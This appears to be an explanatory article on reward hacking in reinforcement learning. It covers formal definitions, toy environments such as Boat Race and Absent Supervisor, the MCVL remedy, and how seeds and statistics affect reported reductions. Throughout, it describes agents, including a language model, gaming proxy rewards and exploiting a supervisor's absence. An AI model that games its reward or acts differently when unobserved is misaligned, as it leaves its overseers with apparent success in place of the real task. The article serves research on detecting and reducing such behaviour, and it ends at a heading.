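# How reductions in reward hacking are reported in reinforcement learning: seeds, significance tests and toy environments

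## What a reported reduction in reward hacking measures

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, which returns a number, the reward, after each step. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards. The designer writes the reward as a formula or takes it from a sensor, and neither fully captures what the designer wants. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits these omissions to raise the reward while reducing or neglecting what the designer wanted.

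Papers often sum up the effect of a remedy for reward hacking in one percentage. For example, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) credits its combined remedy with a "54.6% reduction in hacking frequency", with a 9.1% loss in performance. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know what the experimenters counted, how many agents they trained separately, and which baseline they used. These choices can change the percentage greatly, even within a single experiment.

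### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the one the agent observes and learns to maximise. The true reward represents the designer's intended objective. The agent never sees it, and experimenters use it only to score the agent. In most real applications nobody can write down the true reward, which is why designers use a proxy. Much of the experimental work therefore takes place in small artificial environments where the experimenter has written both rewards.

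In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the return that policy π earns on average. Take two reward functions, a proxy R₁ and a true reward R₂, with average returns J₁ and J₂, and a set Π of policies that the agent might adopt. The pair is hackable relative to Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

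J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ increases the proxy reward and decreases the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values the attic at 1 and the two rooms at 2. This proxy and the true reward are therefore a hackable pair. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe among policies that only choose which rooms to clean, because no change of rooms can increase the proxy reward and decrease the true reward.

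Skalse and colleagues prove that, when agents may randomise their actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable before training starts, though they caution that this is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never find the exploit. A remedy that changes neither reward function cannot change hackability. A paper that reports a reduction must therefore count something that happens during or after training, and papers define it differently.

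Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply the inequality to learning, so a policy update induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare the optimised policy with a fixed "base policy". They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits, which rules out absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned.

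These definitions can disagree about whether a behavior is reward hacking. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a sensor that counts cells not visibly dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. It learned to use the rug, and its true reward, the number of deliveries, stayed near zero throughout training. Because the true reward was never high enough to fall much, the update-based definition finds almost no hacking, although the behavior is clearly hacking. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the base policy. The behavior is hacking compared with a robot that delivers dirt, but perhaps not compared with one that wanders at random. The looser wording above, "lowering or neglecting", covers this case but is less precise.

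### AI Safety Gridworlds and Boat Race

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known set of test environments for problems of this kind, and Opryshko and colleagues still use two of them. A gridworld is a small board, here at most 10 by 10 cells, on which the agent moves one cell left, right, up or down at each step. An episode, one attempt at the task, lasts at most 100 steps. Besides the reward function R, each environment has a performance function R* that the agent never observes. R* scores what the designer wants, so it serves as the true reward.

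Leike and colleagues call an environment a specification problem when R and R* differ. In their tomato-watering environment, for example, the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. They call an environment a robustness problem when R and R* are the same and the agent faces some other difficulty, such as a lava lake that shifts by one cell between training and testing. Reward hacking can occur only in the specification problems, so an agent that walks into the lava has failed but has not hacked its reward.

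Leike and colleagues designed the hidden score, R*, to measure task performance as well as safety, so an agent that harmlessly does nothing can score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. A low R* therefore doesn't prove that an agent hacked its reward.

A hack is easy to follow move by move in Boat Race. The board is a ring of eight cells around a central wall. The four corners are plain, and the four cells between them have arrows pointing clockwise. The designer wants the boat to sail laps. The boat loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow cell in the clockwise direction. In the published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the hidden score rises by 1 for each clockwise move and drops by 1 for each move backwards or into a wall.

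A boat that starts in a corner and follows the track as intended earns 3 − 1 = 2 points for moving onto an arrow and −1 for moving to the next corner. A lap of eight steps earns 4 points, so 100 steps earn 50 points, with a hidden score of 100. If the boat instead moves back and forth between its starting corner and the first arrow, it still earns 2 points for each move onto the arrow and −1 for each move back. After 100 steps it also has 50 points, but its hidden score is 0. The rewards are identical at every step, so they can't be used to distinguish the two behaviors.

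(A tie is not yet hackability in the strict sense, which needs the two scores to disagree. A clumsy boat supplies the disagreement. If it sails clockwise for 80 steps and bumps into walls for the other 20, it earns 20 points and a hidden score of 60. Swapping it for the dithering boat lifts the reward from 20 to 50 and cuts the hidden score from 60 to 0.)

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on Boat Race, and both learned to move back and forth between two cells. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) later found the same loop in a language model that played a text version.

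### MuJoCo tasks

The other common test bed is MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies and their contact with the ground. In a MuJoCo task the agent controls a robot, such as an arm that must reach a target or a pair of legs that must walk. It reads joint angles and velocities as real numbers and sets the force at each joint. Positions and moves vary continuously, unlike in a gridworld, which has a few dozen positions and a handful of moves. Hacking can also be a matter of degree, such as a gait that scores well by vibrating.

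Reward hacking is easier to count cleanly when researchers build the exploit into the environment. Opryshko and colleagues gave a simulated arm a hidden button that gives a one-time bonus of 50 once the arm has spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region, and they left the bonus out of the true score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead uses score cut-offs, so a walking robot meets the intended objective above 110 and a hopping robot above 42. The cut-offs derive from reference policies trained with a penalty on sharp joint accelerations, which averaged 108.3 and 41.1 across 20 seeds. Both averages are just below the cut-offs, and a small change in a cut-off could reclassify many agents.

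### Steps, episodes, runs and seeds

An experiment of this kind produces data at three levels. A step is one move and its reward, an episode contains many steps, and a run is one complete, independent training of an agent over many episodes. In Boat Race, Leike and colleagues trained each agent for 1 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and repeated this with 20 seeds. Each algorithm therefore had 20 runs, totalling 200,000 episodes and 20 million steps. Because A2C sometimes collapses, they discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs and averaged the remaining 15, so their curves describe the runs that went reasonably well.

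A training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the sources of randomness: the network's initial weights, exploration, the order in which the algorithm revisits stored experience, chance events in the environment, and the graphics hardware, which can make two runs with the same seed differ. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) therefore treats an algorithm's performance as a random variable and each run as one draw from it.

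An evaluation seed fixes the chance events in the new episodes used to test an agent after training, such as which tomatoes dry out. A thousand of these episodes can measure precisely how one agent behaves, but they don't show whether a second training run from another seed would have produced an agent that hacks its reward.

Papers do not always separate tests of the environment from tests of trained agents. Osei's 20 "seeds" are 20 random room layouts, on which hand-written policies confirm that hiding dirt earns as much reward as removing it. Osei compares learned behaviour using one final test episode from a baseline agent and one from a constrained agent, whose training reward penalises hiding or abandoning dirt.

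### Five measures of one experiment

The usual measures are these:

- visits to a forbidden cell, or uses of a forbidden action, per episode
- the share of episodes in which the agent hacks
- the share of runs whose agent hacks
- the gap between proxy return and true return
- the true return itself

All five measures can come from the same log files and still give different results. In an invented gridworld with a trap cell, the proxy reward gives 4 points for the first entry into the trap in each episode and 1 point for each further entry, though none of these entries has any value to the designer. An experimenter trains ten agents with the ordinary algorithm and ten with a remedy, and tests each on 100 episodes. Eight of the ordinary agents hack, each in 75 of its 100 episodes, entering the trap five times in each of those episodes. Six of the agents trained with the remedy hack, each in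 50 episodes, entering the trap once in each. The remedy also makes agents too cautious, and many of them run out of time before they finish the real task.

| Measure | Baseline | With remedy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap entries per episode | 3.0 | 0.3 | −90% |
| Gap between proxy and true return | 4.8 | 1.2 | −75% |
| Share of hacking episodes | 60% | 30% | −50% |
| Share of hacking runs | 80% | 60% | −25% |
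| True return (best possible: 8) | 4.0 | 4.4 | +10% |

A relative reduction is the fall in a measure divided by its baseline value, so the experimenter could truthfully report a 90% or a 25% reduction in reward hacking, depending on the measure. The share of hacking runs also depends on the rule for counting a run as hacking. The table counts a run if its agent ever enters the trap. If the rule required the agent to enter the trap in more than 60 of 100 episodes, the figure would go from eight runs to none, a 100% reduction, with no change in any agent's behaviour.

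The last row, true return, helps detect under-optimisation, which is training too weak for the agent to learn either the task or the exploit. An agent that had learned nothing would also avoid the trap most of the time, so it would score well on the first four rows. Its true return would be low, but so would that of an agent that hacks, so true return alone cannot distinguish the two.

Osei's results show the same disagreement in real data. Cover actions fell from 2 with the baseline robot to 0 with the constrained one, a reduction of 100%. True reward rose from 0 to 2 out of a possible 4, and the final proxy reading was 23 for both. Osei also totals the gap between proxy and true reward over the episode, which fell from 2 to 1, or 50%. Since the constrained robot took no cover actions, the remaining unit can only be dirt that it picked up and still held when time ran out, although Osei describes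 the final policy as free of this behavior. The baseline total also looks doubtful, because 20 cells read as clean at the start and a final reading of 23 implies a rise of 3, but Osei reports a rise of 2.

### Spread and uncertainty

Every number in the table is an average over agents that differ. The standard deviation, s, measures how widely individual runs scatter around their mean. The standard error, s/√n for n runs, measures how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the whole experiment. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged. A plot with narrow standard-error bars can therefore come from agents that behave very differently, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against reporting standard errors at all.

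A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. For roughly bell-shaped data it is the mean plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of runs and t depends on n (2.26 for ten runs). If the ten agents with the remedy have a mean true return of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error (s/√n) is 0.63 and the interval runs from 3.0 to 5.8. Scores in reinforcement learning are often lopsided, so many papers, including Opryshko and colleagues', use a bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the runs thousands of times and measuring how much the mean varies.

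A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the remedy had no effect. If the baseline agents' scores vary just as widely, the rise from 4.0 to 4.4 has a p-value of about 0.66, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about two out of three experiments. The p-value is not the probability that the remedy works, and it doesn't show whether the measure was sensible.

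### Three views of credibility

Researchers disagree about which part of this chain matters most. Some emphasise the environment. They prefer a small, simple environment to a realistic but less clear one, because an experimenter who wrote the true reward and knows where the exploit lies can see when behaviour changes. Statistically minded critics answer that nobody can tell a remedy from a lucky seed without a fair account of how runs vary. *Position* (2024) goes further and warns against blind trust even in bootstrap intervals when they come from only a few seeds. Others are concerned with validity. A narrow interval shows that trap entries were measured precisely, but whether the result also applies to reward hacking depends on how well trap entries match the behaviour that the designer feared.

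## The case for small environments where the true objective is known

When a remedy for reward hacking appears to work in a large system, it is hard to know why. The agent may never have found an exploit, or it may have found one that the experimenter's score doesn't capture. In a gridworld, the experimenter writes both the exploit and the true reward, so they can count how often the agent uses the exploit and compute the true reward exactly for any policy. They can also remove the exploit, or make it harmless, and retrain the agent with everything else unchanged.

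Leike and colleagues argue that simplicity "limits confounding factors in experiments", and they describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely on a board of at most 100 cells is unlikely to behave safely somewhere far more complicated. They acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove an algorithm has no safety problems. Success in a toy environment can still show whether a particular mechanism does what its inventors think it does.

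*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing any new algorithm first in an environment so simple that researchers are highly confident of the outcome, and only then on standard benchmarks. An example of such a simple environment is a small gridworld where the agent must remember that pressing a button unlocks a reward.

Small environments also need less computation. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimate that the original evidence for Rainbow, one of the algorithms that failed on Boat Race, took about 34,200 hours on graphics processors, with five runs of five days each on 57 Atari games. They repeated the study on small control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The slowest of these trained in under two hours on an ordinary processor, so they could run each setting 100 times. They reached the same broad conclusion, that Rainbow's components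 work best in combination, but also found that one component could hurt performance when added alone. They studied performance, not reward hacking, but small environments save computation in either case. According to *Position*, reliably identifying the best algorithm on a benchmark can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each pairing of algorithm and environment. The paper proposes, as an alternative to rankings, experiments that explain an algorithm's behaviour.

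Experiments on Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), the method of Opryshko and colleagues, are a good example of what small environments can establish and of how easily an experimenter can give a remedy more help than it would get in practice.

### How MCVL screens experience

MCVL is added to an existing learning algorithm, DDQN for the gridworlds and TD3 for the simulated robots. Both algorithms store experience as transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording a situation, the action taken, the reward received and the situation that followed. The agent keeps transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. If the transitions that teach a hack never enter the buffer, the agent shouldn't learn the hack, but it is difficult to recognise those transitions without seeing the true reward.

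Opryshko and colleagues take their solution from an older theoretical idea, current utility optimisation: an agent should judge any change to itself by what it values now, before the change. (A person who refuses an addictive drug reasons this way. They know that they would want the drug after taking it, and they refuse because of what they want today.) In MCVL, two learned functions represent what the agent currently values. The reward model R̂(s, a) predicts the observed reward for an action, and the value function Q(s, a) predicts the total of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. Together they score a stretch of n steps:

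Ĝ = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The discount factor γ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. In the gridworlds γ is 0.95 and n is 30, so the value function at the end has a weight of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, and most of the score comes from the reward model.

For each new transition, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold (0.05 in the gridworlds, where rewards lie between −1 and 1), it stores the transition without further checks.
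2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, which ranges from 500 in Box Moving to 7,500 in Rocks and Diamonds among the gridworlds. One copy trains on the existing buffer, and the other has the new transition added to every batch.
3. It freezes R̂ and Q at their current values, runs both copies from the same starting situations, and averages Ĝ over 20 or more attempts.
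4. It stores the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

Box Moving, a gridworld that Opryshko and colleagues built for this purpose, shows why this can work. The agent walks up and down a corridor, and stepping on an arrow moves a box in the arrow's direction. The designer wants the box to go up. A faulty tile at the bottom pays 5 points whenever the agent steps on it, and the agent can collect these points repeatedly by using the down-arrows, which move the box the wrong way. When the agent first hits the tile, the algorithm compares two copies of the agent, one trained on that transition and one trained without it. The first copy learns to keep returning to the tile. The frozen reward model has not learned about the 5 points, so it gives that copy a lower score for mostly moving the box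 down, and the algorithm discards the transition. The reward model therefore never learns about the 5 points, and the algorithm rejects the transition again on the next visit.

The check did not reliably prevent hacking when Opryshko and colleagues replaced the long forecast with a comparison of the policy before and after a single update. The policy changes only once the value function has begun to assign the hack a high value, and by then the reward model does too. An early version without the second copy forecast only one future and compared it with the current agent. It sometimes let hacks through because the forecast copy had improved at the ordinary task just by training for longer.

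They also prove a guarantee. Suppose the score is never more than ε away from the true return for either copy. Then the algorithm rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, because in the worst case the score is ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other. With exact simulation, their bound on ε is

ε ≤ [(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)] · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q,

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors that the reward model and the value function make anywhere. For γ = 0.95 and n = 30 this comes to about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. A reward model that is wrong by 0.5 about a single cell therefore pushes the 2ε threshold to almost 16, on a scale where no return can exceed 20. Opryshko and colleagues call the bound conservative, since both copies share the same scoring errors and these partly cancel. Still, the guarantee assumes an accurate reward model, and whether the agent has one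 is largely what the experiments have to find out.

### Seven tasks with known exploits

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three MuJoCo tasks, each with a different exploit.

| Task | Exploit | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A tile pays 5 points and draws the agent towards moving the box down | Moving the box up |
| Absent Supervisor | A shortcut cell carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, in half of episodes | The penalty always applies |
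| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered | Tomatoes that are really watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for a delivered rock from −1 to +10 per step | Diamonds count +1 and rocks −1 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding the tip in a small region for 15 steps pays 50 points | Closeness to the target, with little effort |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Contact force above 400 at a speed above 3.5 adds ten times the force | The usual walking reward, without the bonus |
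| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | A front tip below −0.23 at a speed above 6 adds 1 point per millimetre | Forward speed minus effort |

The Ant and HalfCheetah bonuses imitate real sensor faults. For example, hard footfalls can saturate a robot's accelerometer and make the robot seem to move faster than it does. A single Ant step that meets both conditions adds more than 4,000 points, while the plots of true return for a whole Ant episode stop at 4,000. Planted exploits this large are easy to detect, which is useful here, but natural ones may be much subtler.

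Opryshko and colleagues trained each method with 10 seeds per task. They report the results as learning curves with bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals and give no table of final scores, so readers cannot quote a percentage reduction from the paper. The ordinary algorithms hacked their reward. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward, though its mean in HalfCheetah was slightly lower but within the interval. In three of the gridworlds, MCVL reached good performance sooner than that agent, perhaps because rejecting disruptive transitions early acts as a kind of curriculum. "Comparable" here means that the curves lie close together, and with ten runs a modest shortfall could go undetected.

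### What the controls rule out

All the methods start from the same pretrained weights and replay buffer and use the same training settings, so a difference between two curves should come from the one thing the experimenters changed.

The base learner, plain DDQN or TD3 without MCVL, has to hack the reward for the experiment to test whether MCVL prevents hacking. If the base learner had never found the +5 tile, the absence of hacking with MCVL would show only that the tile was hard to find.

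The Oracle is the same base learner trained on the true reward, which MCVL never receives. Comparing MCVL with the Oracle would reveal under-optimisation, because an agent that avoided the hack only by acting too cautiously or learning poorly would score well below the Oracle. The Oracle also shows that this algorithm can learn the task with this much training.

In the MuJoCo tasks, MCVL performed substantially better than Frozen, a policy that stops learning after pretraining. MCVL must therefore have continued to learn something useful after pretraining, rather than merely preserving the harmless behaviour it had learned from pretraining data without hacks.

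On their project page, Opryshko and colleagues call the No-Hack variant of Box Moving "the crucial control". It moves the +5 tile to the top of the corridor, where collecting the points doesn't stop the agent from moving the box up, so the reward is just as unexpected but harmless. A filter that rejected every surprising reward would look excellent in the original version but fail in this one. MCVL accepted every transition and learned the Oracle's policy. In a related test in the original Box Moving, a version of MCVL that discarded all transitions with surprising rewards, without forecasting anything, also threw away useful data and never reached the best performance. Only Box Moving has a No-Hack variant. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that MCVL sometimes rejected legitimate transitions in HalfCheetah, but that environment has no equivalent control to measure how often.

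The most informative comparison appears mostly in an appendix. In it, the agent trains without forecasting or rejection, using the predictions of a reward model frozen after pretraining instead of the observed reward. This much simpler method matched the Oracle's true performance in five of the seven tasks. For those five, a reward model fitted to clean data was enough, and forecasting and rejection added little to average true performance.

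That leaves two tasks. In Absent Supervisor the simpler method collapsed: nine of its ten runs ended below the worst Oracle run, and a paired t-test against MCVL gave p < 0.0001. In Tomato Watering it learned to use the bucket, but Opryshko and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair, because MCVL's check had access to a simulator that the simpler method had no way to use. So the clean evidence that forecasting improves true performance comes from one gridworld. (Even there the label is debatable. They say that dropping the check induces reward hacking, but the agent's observed return stayed low too, whereas their definition requires it to rise. The agent was probably chasing errors in its reward model.)

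Whether the check counts as a success also depends on the measure. In Ant, it does if a paper reports the gap between proxy and true return, but not if it reports mean true return. The simpler method matched the Oracle on true performance there, but it collected about 2.7 times as much proxy reward as MCVL, so its gap was much larger. In one Ant run, the policy drove the frozen model's predicted return far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

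None of this counts against toy environments. If a large study had compared only the full method with an unprotected agent, its researchers would have attributed all seven successes to the forecasting. Here the researchers could test the method's components separately because the main experiments took only about 20 days of GPU time, compared with 1,425 days for Rainbow's original evaluation.

### Testing a rival remedy against known policies

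Knowing the right policy and the hacking policy in advance also allows a test that would be impossible in most real systems. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for visiting different situations from those a trusted reference policy visits. The agent maximises J(π) − λD(π), where J is the observed return, D measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Opryshko and colleagues used Frozen as the reference and asked whether any λ could make the Oracle score higher on this objective than both the hacking policy and Frozen.

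J_F, J_O and J_H are the observed returns of the Frozen, Oracle and hacking policies, and D_O and D_H are the distances of the Oracle and hacking policies from Frozen. The Oracle beats Frozen only if λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O, because a stronger penalty would outweigh its gain in return. If the hacking policy is further from Frozen than the Oracle is, the Oracle beats the hacking policy only if λ > (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O). With invented returns of 10 for Frozen, 20 for the Oracle and 100 for the hacking policy, and distances of 2 for the Oracle and 4 for the hacking policy, no λ meets both conditions, because it would have to be below 5 and above 40.

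The test for a workable λ covered four gridworlds, two distance measures and two ways of making the policies partly random, with ten seeds per combination. In nine of the 16 combinations, no seed had a workable λ. Those nine include all four combinations for Rocks and Diamonds.

This is a neat argument, but it isn't a head-to-head comparison. It ranks three fixed policies without training an agent with the penalty, and a better reference policy might widen the range of λ that works. The results also depend heavily on how the policies randomise their actions. In Absent Supervisor, a workable λ existed for every seed under one method but for only 40% to 50% of seeds under the other. In Box Moving, one existed for 0% of seeds under the first method and 40% to 60% under the second.

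### How much help does the method get?

MCVL needs initial data without hacks. Opryshko and colleagues report that without pretraining, it hacks just as the base learner does. They argue that this requirement is unavoidable, because an agent that has seen only proxy reward has no basis for telling progress from exploitation. Little pretraining was needed in Box Moving, where some random seeds avoided hacking after 100 steps and all did after 300, when most had not yet mastered even the safe version of the task.

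The source of the data is a harder problem. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected it in a "Safe" variant with the exploit removed. A designer must already know the exploit to build this variant, and could then often just repair the reward. They reply that the Safe data never reveals the true reward in situations where it differs from the proxy reward. This is correct, but the reward model can still learn from the data most of what it needs to avoid the exploit. In the Safe variant of Absent Supervisor, the supervisor is always present, so the reward model learns that the shortcut cell is always bad and applies this to episodes without a supervisor.

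The supplementary material, which may not have been peer reviewed, reports tests of how well the lesson carries over to altered boards. Drawing ten supervisors on the board instead of one, a purely visual change, made the rejection of hacking transitions less consistent because the reward model's predictions became inaccurate. Removing two walls after pretraining opened a shorter route that avoided the penalty cell. The agent learned to do better than before, but the rejections again became less reliable.

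The MuJoCo tasks are more reassuring here because they need no Safe variant. The agent pretrains in the full environment on random movements, which hardly ever trigger the bonus, for 30,000 steps in Reacher and 100,000 in Ant and HalfCheetah. This approach works as long as the exploit is hard to find by accident. Opryshko and colleagues mention filtered data, simpler tasks and human demonstrations as other possible sources, but did not test them.

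In the main experiments, the agent also had the help of an exact simulator. It scored the two copies by running them in the true environment, so it could try out a possible future self without consequences. In Box Moving, Opryshko and colleagues replaced the true environment with a small neural network trained on 50 episodes of random moves to predict the next situation, and MCVL still matched the Oracle. They argue that the simulation needn't be exact, because both copies face the same errors and only their ranking matters. That is plausible, but they tested a learned simulator only in the simplest of the seven tasks and left the others for future work.

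Tomato Watering is the weakest of the seven results because it depended on a simulator that the experimenters supplied. The bucket hides the real state of the tomatoes from the agent, and MCVL resisted it only when the simulator tracked the real tomatoes. The experimenters compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. An agent that had to learn its simulator from the same misleading observations might not learn the tomatoes' real state.

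### What the researchers claim for the evaluation

Opryshko and colleagues state that their evaluation shows MCVL's effectiveness across diverse hacking mechanisms "rather than providing a controlled benchmark". They do not claim that MCVL would beat other remedies in general, or that an accurate reward model will always be available. They predict that forecasting will matter more when a small set of seed data can't capture the true reward, but the main evidence for this so far is the Absent Supervisor environment.

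The MCVL paper also describes a kind of reward hacking that the method would not stop. If the reward model already values the bad behaviour, the check would not reject it. The paper's example is CoastRunners, a video game in which a boat learned to collect boosts instead of following the course. MCVL would probably fail completely in Boat Race, the gridworld version of the same problem. Moving back and forth there earns the same reward at every step as sailing laps, so the rewards would match the model's predictions and the transitions would enter the buffer without a forecast. Even if MCVL did run a forecast, the two policies would tie, and MCVL accepts transitions when there is a tie.

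## The case that no reduction counts without run-to-run uncertainty

Training the same agent twice from different seeds produces two different agents, and sometimes only one of them hacks its reward. Researchers who want better statistics in reinforcement learning conclude that an average over a few runs depends partly on luck. Controlling the environment carefully, as Opryshko and colleagues did with MCVL, doesn't remove that luck. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ask of every result whether new runs under different random conditions would lead to similar findings. A percentage reported without run-to-run uncertainty doesn't show whether they would.

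### Why identical settings produce different agents

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares the causes of run-to-run variation to nature and nurture. Two agents start with different random weights, then collect different experience because they act differently or encounter different chance events. In ordinary supervised learning, both networks would train on the same fixed dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data. A small early difference changes which states the agent visits, which changes what it learns and therefore which states it visits next.

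Suppose the trap cell in the invented gridworld lies in a corner far from the start. One agent wanders into the corner in its tenth episode, learns that the trap gives reward, and keeps returning, so most of its later experience comes from the area around the trap. Another agent with the same settings finds the goal first and soon stops exploring. By the end of training, the first agent hacks in nearly every episode and the second never does.

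Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. The scores were sometimes roughly bell-shaped, but often lopsided or split into two clusters. A standard test found significant evidence against a bell curve in about 68% of cases. On a task that requires swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of PPO runs failed, with scores near zero, and the usual range of mean plus or minus one standard deviation did not include them. (If 70% of runs scored 800 and 30% scored 0, the mean would be 560 and the standard deviation about 367, so the range would be 193 to 927.) For comparison, they also trained simple image classifiers 100 times each, and the middle 90% of those runs never spanned more than 5% of the scoring range.

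Fixing the seed doesn't remove the need to report run-to-run uncertainty. When Agarwal and colleagues trained an Atari-playing algorithm called DER twice on the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because graphics processors don't always repeat a calculation exactly. Even a repeatable run would show only how the algorithm performs with that seed.

### Ten identical runs, split in two

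Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) give the best-known demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The averages were far apart, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A reader who saw the two curves unlabelled would probably have taken them for different algorithms.

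Henderson and colleagues describe these numbers as an average t-test across the whole of training, so they don't come from a single comparison of final scores. A single t-test of five runs against five with t = −9.09 would give a p-value between about 0.00002 and 0.0008, depending on how it handles unequal spreads. The average is hard to interpret because neighbouring points on a learning curve provide little separate evidence. Five runs that learn to gallop early will be ahead at most later points too.

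The choice of split matters even more. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and one of them always puts the five best runs against the five worst. If ten runs have evenly spaced final scores of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, the bottom five average 300, the top five average 800, and a t-test gives t = 5 and p = 0.001. Henderson and colleagues say they split the runs into two sets of five, but not how they chose the sets, so their demonstration shows that seeds alone can produce a convincing false difference, but not how often. If the test's assumptions held, about six of the 126 splits would have a p-value below 0.05.

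Another of their results is more relevant to headline percentages. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the algorithm ACKTR scored 44% higher on average than its rival DDPG, but the 95% bootstrap interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%. A 44% reduction in reward hacking from a similar number of runs could be just as uncertain.

### A hundred runs per game

Measuring how often small experiments mislead requires training many runs and repeatedly drawing small groups from them. Agarwal and colleagues did this on Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an algorithm plays each of 26 games for 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Researchers rescale the scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1, and usually report the median across games. Most earlier papers used three or five runs and reported point estimates (single numbers with no range around them).

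Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each hundred to simulate many repeats of a small experiment. The medians varied widely, and several published values were well above or below what the algorithm would score on average. They also compared one algorithm, SPR, with itself across many random splits, which makes the test fairer than the HalfCheetah demonstration. Even with 100 runs on each side, the two medians could differ by 20%. On this benchmark, the median needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough.

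Using more runs also removes bias in the sample median across games. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 points between five runs and 100 runs, while its average lead over a competing algorithm was only 0.08 points.

### The stratified bootstrap

Few laboratories can afford 100 runs per task, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend tools that work with three to ten. The first is an interval. For an algorithm with N runs on each of M tasks, the procedure is:

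1. For each task separately, draw N scores at random from its N runs, and put each score back after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary of interest from all M × N drawn scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions).
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

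The bootstrap is "stratified" because it resamples runs within each task, so every task keeps its weight. It works well because it pools the tasks. Three runs on a single task allow only ten distinct resamples, whose averages all lie between the worst run and the best. With three runs on each of 26 tasks, there are 10²⁶ possible resamples.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by treating the results of 200 runs of DER as the truth and counting how often intervals from smaller sets of runs contained it. For the score across all games, intervals from ten runs per game were about as reliable as they should be, but intervals from three were too narrow. For the mean score on a single game, reliable intervals required at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were not enough.

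For MCVL, Opryshko and colleagues drew a separate bootstrap interval for each task from ten runs. If scores in those environments vary as Atari scores do, the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. *Position* sets a much higher minimum of 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Its tests covered many algorithms and several ways of weighting the environments, which may partly explain the higher minimum.

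### Summaries that resist outliers

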